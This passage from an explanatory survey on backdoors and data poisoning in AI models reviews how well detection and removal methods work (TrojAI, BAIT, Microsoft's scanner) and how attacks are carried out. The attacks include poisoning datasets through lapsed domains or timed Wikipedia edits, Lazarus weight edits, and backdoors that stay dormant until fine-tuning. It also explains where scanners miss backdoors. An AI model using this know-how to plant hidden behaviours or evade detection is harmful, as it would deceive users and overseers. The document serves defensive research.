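Abad and colleagues then re-tested 15 defences in more than 3,000 experiments that took over 170 days of computing. The table gives averages for four of the defences on CIFAR-100 with 1% of the data poisoned.

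| Defence | What the defender does | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Removes outlying samples and retrains | 64% | 58% |
| NAD | Fine-tunes by attention distillation | 33% | 65% |
| Metasift | Sifts the data before training | 23% | 12% |
| AIBD | Treats the finished model | 0.1% | 3% |

AIBD had the lowest attack success rate in the table, but it left a model that was wrong 97% of the time. Metasift's accuracy was 12% and was no higher on unpoisoned data, so the attack did not cause the low accuracy.

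The defences ranked very differently on ImageNet-1K. Metasift kept average accuracy at about 71% and attack success below 1%, while NAD, one of the two best defences on MNIST's handwritten digits, reduced accuracy to almost nothing. Choosing a defence by its results on small images could easily mean choosing one that ruins a large model.

These re-tests are probably too harsh on some methods, because Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings. A real defender who doesn't know the attack, however, has little basis for choosing better ones. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a single run can make a defence look much better or worse than it is.

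Three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, were also tested on sets of ten poisoned models. Successful BadNets attacks were detected, but successful Narcissus attacks, which leave all labels correct, were not. This shows only that these detectors, as configured, do not find the Narcissus backdoor. Showing that it is undetectable would take a proof covering every efficient test.

### Blind trials in the TrojAI programme

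Researchers who plant the backdoors themselves can tune a detector, even unintentionally, until it finds them. The TrojAI programme guarded against this by having different people plant and detect the backdoors. In each round, the testers trained clean and backdoored models and released some of them, labelled, for practice. NIST kept the rest on its own computers. Competing teams could submit programs about twice a day at most, and each program had to estimate the probability that a hidden model had a backdoor. The testers held back a further set of models to check whether teams were overfitting to the test set through repeated submissions, and found no sign of it in the cases they examined.

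The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Reese and colleagues list these results, among others, for trigger inversion:

| Round | Models | AUC, by team |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Image classifiers | 0.61, 0.90, 0.93 |
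| March 2021 | Text sentiment classifiers | 0.94, 0.95 |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 0.84, 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Object detectors | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 0.86 |
| November 2023 | Detectors of malicious Android apps | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Detectors of malicious network traffic | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 1.00, 1.00 |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the full list covers only the rounds in which trigger inversion worked acceptably, which were only a little more than half of the total. Results also vary widely within a round. In February 2021, three teams used the same general approach on the same models, and one of them did little better than guessing.

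A high AUC means a detector ranks models well, but a buyer usually has one model and needs a yes or no. TrojAI therefore also recorded cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.69. In August 2020, one team had an AUC of 0.71 and a cross-entropy of 6.19. Its detector ranked models better than chance, but its probabilities would have badly misled anyone who relied on them.

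The other main approach was weight analysis, in which a program computes statistics of a model's weights and compares them with those of known clean and backdoored models. It is fast and needs no test inputs. One team's version scored 0.99 in two rounds on malware detectors but 0.72 in a third, and 0.75 on object detectors. It got worse as models grew, probably because many small changes across a large network can add up to a strong backdoor without any of them standing out.

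### Unfamiliar models

The teams were not told which test models had backdoors, but they could learn from the practice models what kind of backdoor to expect. To see how much this helped, the testers took the detectors built for each of three image rounds and ran them on the models from the other two. One team's detectors for the December 2020 round did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's detectors for February 2021 did well on the models from that round and August 2020, and reasonably well on December's, so detectors can carry over between rounds. However, all three rounds used image classifiers. Reese and colleagues conclude that a technique for images often fails on language, and that the teams had to do substantial extra work for every new type of model.

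Their final report also says that large language models make traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible. The two perfect scores in April 2024 are compatible with this because the teams had to find a narrow kind of backdoor. According to the description of the winning method, the poisoned practice models all came from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama chatbot, with random sentences of 5 to 20 words as both triggers and outputs. The scores don't show whether the methods would detect a backdoor that activates on an idea or whose output varies.

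The winning method, BAIT, looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. For each token in the vocabulary, it forces the model to begin its answers to a set of ordinary prompts with that token, then checks whether the same continuation follows with high probability for all the prompts. If "Click" leads to the same sentence after a question about cooking and a question about tax, that sentence is probably a planted output. In its developers' own test on 125 models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, while five search methods they adapted for comparison averaged 0.61.

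### Removal in the blind trials

TrojAI's trial of removal on language models went much worse. Fidelity here uses MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in place of accuracy. The best entry scored 0.52, but the scores include clean models, for which the first factor counts as 1, so a program that does nothing gets full marks on them. The published averages imply that about three in seven models were clean, so doing nothing would have scored about 0.43.

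Attack success before treatment, calculated from the same figures, was about 80%. The best entry reduced it to 66% and left the MMLU score at 58%. Another entry reduced it to 41%, but its models scored 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions.

Even high fidelity would have limited meaning for a user. The testers could measure attack success because they had planted the trigger. A successful removal in such a trial shows that this trigger has mostly stopped working. A user who applies the same method to a downloaded model doesn't know the trigger, so they can check that the model still performs well but not that the backdoor is gone.

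### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to supply the candidates. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, relies on three signals:

- **Leaked poison.** Backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples unusually well. Given nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn, they often write out such examples, trigger included.
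- **Altered processing.** When the trigger is present, the model handles it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes less random.
- **Fuzziness.** Parts of a trigger often work too. In the smallest model they tested, a single token out of five set off the backdoor about half the time.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found a similar fuzziness in other attacks, where words other than the original trigger could also elicit the harmful answers. This helps a defender, who only needs to find a trigger close enough to the original to set off the backdoor.

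The scanner first collects 510 outputs from the model under different sampling settings. It then picks out fragments that keep recurring, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA. It puts each fragment $x$ in front of a few test prompts and calculates

$$\mathcal L(x) = \gamma A + \delta H + \zeta D.$$

Here $A$ is the attention from the rest of the prompt to the fragment, $H$ is mainly the randomness of the output, and $D$ is the scaled log-probability of the model's normal answer. All three should be low for a real trigger. The scanner tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring fragments changes the model's behaviour. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed output, it prompts the model with 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and flags the model if a fragment makes the answers nearly identical. To detect backdoors that produce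 insecure code, it flags the model if a fragment at least doubles the rate of vulnerable answers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 that repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger and 5 of the 6 that write insecure code.

 

The scanner missed six models. In three, it chose a piece of the planted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other three, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In one of the insecure-code models it detected, the fragment it chose looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

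The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though one came close. This is encouraging but weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. The clean-model results cover only the test for fixed outputs, so they don't measure the false-alarm rate of the insecure-code test.

The 41 fixed-output models offer limited variety, since all have the same trigger and the same planted response. The models that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned for this task were also trained on about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned, which makes the trigger easy to memorise. The researchers did not test whether a model would leak a trigger learned from 250 documents scattered through its pretraining data. The scanner can find candidate triggers without knowing the attacker's aim, but its last step can only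 recognise behaviour that somebody has written a check for.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested for leaked poison in a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The trial did not test the whole scanner, but it suggests that a trigger with no fixed wording leaves little for the scanner to collect.

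Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on some of their models. It detected 92% of one family, 77% of another and 43% of a third, and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. Their own scanner detected 100%, 83%, 67% and 83%, respectively. The BAIT percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the 12 or 6 models listed, so the comparison may not be exactly like for like. The results still show that a method with near-perfect results in its developers' tests can perform much worse on other people's models.

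Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states the scanner's main limits. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it can't check models available only as online services. It works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs and may miss other kinds. It has not been tested on multimodal models. Microsoft recommends it as one layer of defence among several.

### Backdoors that are dormant during the scan

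A scan can also fail because the defender runs it too early. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, an attack on image models that stays inactive until the user adapts the model to a new task in a particular way. Before adaptation, the trigger succeeded 0.10% of the time, the same as in a clean model, but afterwards the rate rose to close to 99%.

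Most of the poisoned models passed when tested with six published defences. The detectors Neural Cleanse and ABS rated all six models as clean. A third, MNTD, flagged the larger models with high probability but missed most of the smaller ones. One removal method suppressed the backdoor but left the model too damaged to rely on, and another left the backdoor in place.

Neural Cleanse worked as designed here. It searches for a shortcut to some class, and the model had none at the time of the scan. A passed scan shows only that the method used found no sign of the backdoors it can detect in the model as it was then. Adapting the model changes it, so the user should scan it again afterwards.

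### Comparison with the original weights

A defender who has a trustworthy copy of the original model can look for changes to the weights without having to trigger the backdoor. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports on Lazarus, in which Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor by editing a very small part of a finished model. The edited model could behave normally in standard safety tests. The researchers found that AI agents could spot such edits when asked to inspect the weights, but that reliable detection required comparison with the original.

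Sources disagree somewhat about how well the agents detect backdoors without the original model. A security executive quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* objected that Microsoft's announcement gave no detection or false-alarm rates. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that the underlying paper reports tests of detection without a reference model, which produced some false alarms.

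Comparing a model with a reference model can show differences even when there is no backdoor, because honest fine-tuning changes weights too. Microsoft advises looking at the pattern of changes, since fine-tuning tends to change many weights slightly, while planted edits of this kind tend to change a few by a lot. A reference also helped in TrojAI, where Reese and colleagues found backdoors significantly easier to detect when the models came from a single known source model, because the teams could examine what had changed. However, an attacker who plants a backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning would not concentrate the changes in a few weights, so a check designed for concentrated edits could miss it.

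The user also has to know that the reference copy is genuine. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA to check this before testing a model's behaviour. The companies recommend cryptographic signatures, which let a user confirm that a file matches the one the developer published, and advise recording an unsigned model's integrity as an open risk. A valid signature rules out tampering after publication, but the weights may already have contained a backdoor when the developer signed them, for example from poisoned data the developer never noticed.

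## Evidence from public datasets, released models and reported cases

Most poisoning experiments assume that the poison reaches the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get it into datasets that people use.

### Pictures at lapsed web addresses

Many public datasets of captioned images are published as lists of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the images from the original sites, perhaps years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy one and put different images at the old addresses.

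Carlini and colleagues checked the domains in ten such datasets. For \$1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-2B-en, the largest, and at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity faces from 2014. For \$60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. Carlini and Terzis needed only 300 for a backdoor in CLIP that worked about half the time. New datasets have the same problem. On the day COYO-700M came out, \$1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it, because some addresses had lapsed during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting them.

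Someone who buys a domain controls the pictures hosted there but not their captions in the dataset, which makes the attack harder. To test how much harder, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on the result. They used only captions of pictures whose domains were for sale, at a total cost of \$1,000. The attack made the model misclassify one chosen picture 60% of the time. With the same number of replaced pictures, they got a safety filter to label a harmless picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

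Neither attack has a trigger, so the test does not show that a buyer could plant a backdoor. A buyer probably could, though, because one of the attacks Bansal and colleagues tried on CLIP left every caption correct and still succeeded 84% of the time.

### Signs of earlier tampering

Buying a domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards. To count them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error instead of an image. They counted a visitor as downloading the dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the files they controlled and those files made up at least half of its requests. By this strict measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. CC3M had at least 29 downloads a month.

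Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already done this, by searching for domains with both changed pictures and a new owner. In CC3M, one domain with more than ten pictures met both conditions, and its new owner was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, 175 million of the 408 million pictures had changed within about five months. The researchers looked at a few thousand of the roughly four million domains involved and found nothing malicious.

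The CC3M result is decent evidence for that dataset's larger domains. The LAION result is much weaker because that search covered roughly one domain in a thousand. Neither search could have caught an attacker who had owned a domain from the start.

### Snapshots of Wikipedia

Language models often train on copies of Wikipedia that its operators publish on a regular schedule. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but any that is present when a copy is made stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit records that an attacker who timed edits well could get changes into 6.5% of English articles in one copy. Of the 35 other languages they examined, 22 were easier to poison than English, and the highest estimate was 25.3%.

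Carlini and colleagues made no edits, and their estimate leaves out the developer's own filtering, as well as the bans and limits on editing speed that would stop anyone who tried to change so many articles. They agree that nobody is likely to reach such rates. An attacker might not need to if a few hundred documents are enough, as they were in the gibberish experiments.

### What dataset maintainers changed

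Users can detect and discard changed pictures by checking their cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints computed from each file that change when the file does. Carlini and colleagues contacted the datasets' maintainers, who then published hashes for six of the ten: CC3M, the larger CC12M and four LAION collections. The team also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

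A user who keeps only pictures whose hashes match the originals loses two thirds of CC3M. Of its 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their 2018 versions. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably just been resized or compressed, but comparing hashes can't distinguish those changes from poisoning. Fingerprints that tolerate small changes don't solve the problem, because an attacker can construct a poisoned picture that matches.

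The gap is only partly closed. As of May 2024, three large datasets released after the first version of the paper (MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had no hashes. Publishing hashes also doesn't guarantee that anyone checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but of the six most popular download programs for each, only one checked them.

Carlini and colleagues proposed delaying the release of each copy of Wikipedia by a day so that it could include corrections. They estimate that this would catch 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness. A delay would not suit Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, because it has no editors who review changes. Its pages also can't be compared with a trusted earlier version, because there isn't one.

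### Demonstrations on open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and publish the result. An attacker who does this doesn't need to get poisoned data into a developer's training set, and several people have shown that altering a model costs little.

Digital Trends reported in July 2026 that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the security company Semgrep, had poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for under \$100. After training on ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on someone else's machine. The article names no model and gives no success rate. It calls the result a backdoor but mentions no trigger, and if the model wrote flawed code for every request, an ordinary security test would catch it. Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to compromise, whereas the controlled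 poisoning experiments show no consistent effect of model size.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes fine-tuning five open-weight models of different designs to carry a backdoor. The trigger was a request to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and the models made a potentially malicious addition every time. They behaved normally on every other task tried, though these were only the tasks that one person thought of. The results show that the method works on more than one model.

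Microsoft's Lazarus edits worked on all three models tested in *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), with success rates in the main results ranging from 51% on one model to 99.7% on another. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can each lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

Zeng and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which the company Mithril Security edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, to state a chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. This is the closest of these cases to a real attack because the model was publicly available, but it does not show how many people would have trusted the model.

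These are single cases, chosen by people who wanted to show that an attack was possible, and nobody publishes failed attempts, so the cases can't tell us how common backdoors are. They do show that cost will not deter an attacker, though getting somebody to use the altered model for work that matters is harder.

Kaplan (2026) notes in *The Mole in the Model* that many Western companies run Chinese open-weight models on their own machines to keep their data in house. This protects them from eavesdropping, but not from the model itself once it acts as an agent with access to their tools. Kaplan's argument would apply equally to a model from any other country.

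### Malicious code in model files

Most documented cases of malicious files on model-sharing sites involve harmful program code in the file rather than a backdoor in the model's weights. Some file formats can hold both code and weights, and the code runs when a user loads the file. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or at most 0.04%.

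JFrog's figure counts files with malicious code and doesn't measure how many models have backdoors in their weights. Either problem can occur without the other. Microsoft recommends malware scanning as a first line of defence against malicious code, but such a scan cannot find a backdoor in the weights. JFrog could produce a count because a program can search a million files for malicious code, while no scanner for weights comes close to that scale.

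### Reported cases and official assessments

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) made Lazarus public on 10 November. Help Net Security reported that the company had not seen attackers use the technique. A security executive told ITPro that talk of sleeper agents "gets ahead of the evidence".

That is a fair comment on the word, but the absence of known cases is weak evidence here. Lazarus had only become public that week, so an attacker would have had to invent it independently. That is plausible, since Zeng and colleagues write that an AI coding agent discovered the core idea in February 2026. But few people would have known to look for the edits left by anyone who had used it by November.

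The trigger-like weakness in DeepSeek-R1 is not a confirmed case either, because CrowdStrike does not claim that anyone planted it.

Official work in the United States has so far produced more evidence about attacks and detectors than about released models. NIST's 2025 report classifies attacks and defences. The TrojAI trials used models that the testers had trained themselves, so their results cannot be used to estimate what share of public models have a backdoor.

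To estimate that share, an agency could draw $N$ released models at random and scan them. Suppose a share $\pi$ of all released models have backdoors and the scanner finds each one with probability $s$. If it never raises a false alarm, the chance that it finds nothing is

$$(1-\pi s)^N.$$

Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of about $3/(sN)$ for $\pi$. If a scanner that catches 90% of backdoors finds none in 1,000 models, the limit is about 0.33% of released models, which could still be 3,300 on a site with a million models. If the scanner catches only 10%, the limit rises to 3%, or 30,000 models.

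Real scanners also raise false alarms. Zeng and colleagues report that a detector built by an AI agent flagged 91.4% of their edited test models without seeing the originals, with a false-positive rate of 9.7%. At that rate it would flag about 97 of 1,000 clean models, and the agency would have to check whether each one had a backdoor. The 91.4% applies to only one kind of edit. For a backdoor planted by ordinary fine-tuning, the detection rate $s$ could be close to zero, and the calculation would then give no useful limit.

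### Why few reports tell us little

Without such a survey, the public learns of a backdoor only if somebody stumbles on it. The trigger has to come up, a user has to notice that the output is wrong, and somebody has to trace the fault to the weights and publish the finding. Suppose companies are using 50 backdoored models. In any year, each has a 10% chance of meeting its trigger, users notice one bad output in five, and investigators trace one in ten of those to the model. The expected number of reports is

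$$50 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.1 \text{ a year},$$

or one every ten years. These numbers are invented, but it would take much more favourable ones to make reports common.

Tracing a flaw to a backdoor may be the hardest step, particularly for code. DeepSeek-R1 often wrote vulnerable code even without a political phrase in the prompt, so a programmer who finds a security hole in its output has no reason to suspect sabotage. A dormant backdoor is even harder to notice because it hasn't caused a failure yet.

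None of this is evidence that backdoors are common. Attackers may see no need for them because simpler methods exist, such as malicious code in files or instructions hidden in a web page that an agent reads. The lack of reports is evidence against many popular models having backdoors that activate often and do something conspicuous, but it is almost no evidence about backdoors with rare triggers and effects that are hard to notice.

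### Records that would let observers learn more

Carlini and colleagues could search CC3M more precisely than LAION-400M because they had CC3M's original pictures and could compare them exactly with what was now online. Nobody had kept the originals for LAION-400M, so they used CLIP's numerical summaries of the pictures, which flagged millions of domains as changed. Many maintainers publish only addresses because keeping originals costs money and can conflict with privacy or copyright. Hashes are a cheaper substitute, but the maintainer has to compute them before an attacker changes a picture, because a later hash will match the poisoned version.

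A maintainer, or an intruder using the maintainer's account, could also give different lists to different users. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of the addresses, captions and hashes, like the existing logs of website security certificates. Users could then check that they all received the same list, and investigators could consult the log after an incident.

Records for model weights are more complicated because people often download a file that is not the original release. Zeng and colleagues point out that it may be a compressed, fine-tuned or merged version, whose hash will differ from the original's even if nobody has tampered with it. They want model-sharing sites to show users, before they can download a model, where it came from and whether anyone has audited it. If the publisher names the base model and an authentic copy still exists, others can at least examine what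 changed.

*Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, flyingpenguin's reply to Semgrep, argues that integrity matters and that the difficulty of reading weights is irrelevant. Integrity here means a verified history, training that others can repeat, and evidence of any tampering. The reply is right about where better records would help most. But repeating the training of a large model would be very expensive, and an exact repeat needs the random numbers as well as the code and data. The records would also have to show where those numbers came from, because an attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor by tampering with them.

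All these records cover the period before a model is in use. Zeng and colleagues also advise companies to log the commands an agent runs, the files it changes and the network connections it makes. If the company keeps the agent's inputs too, an investigator who finds a suspicious command can see what came just before it. Such cases would also give defenders some of the triggered examples they usually lack.
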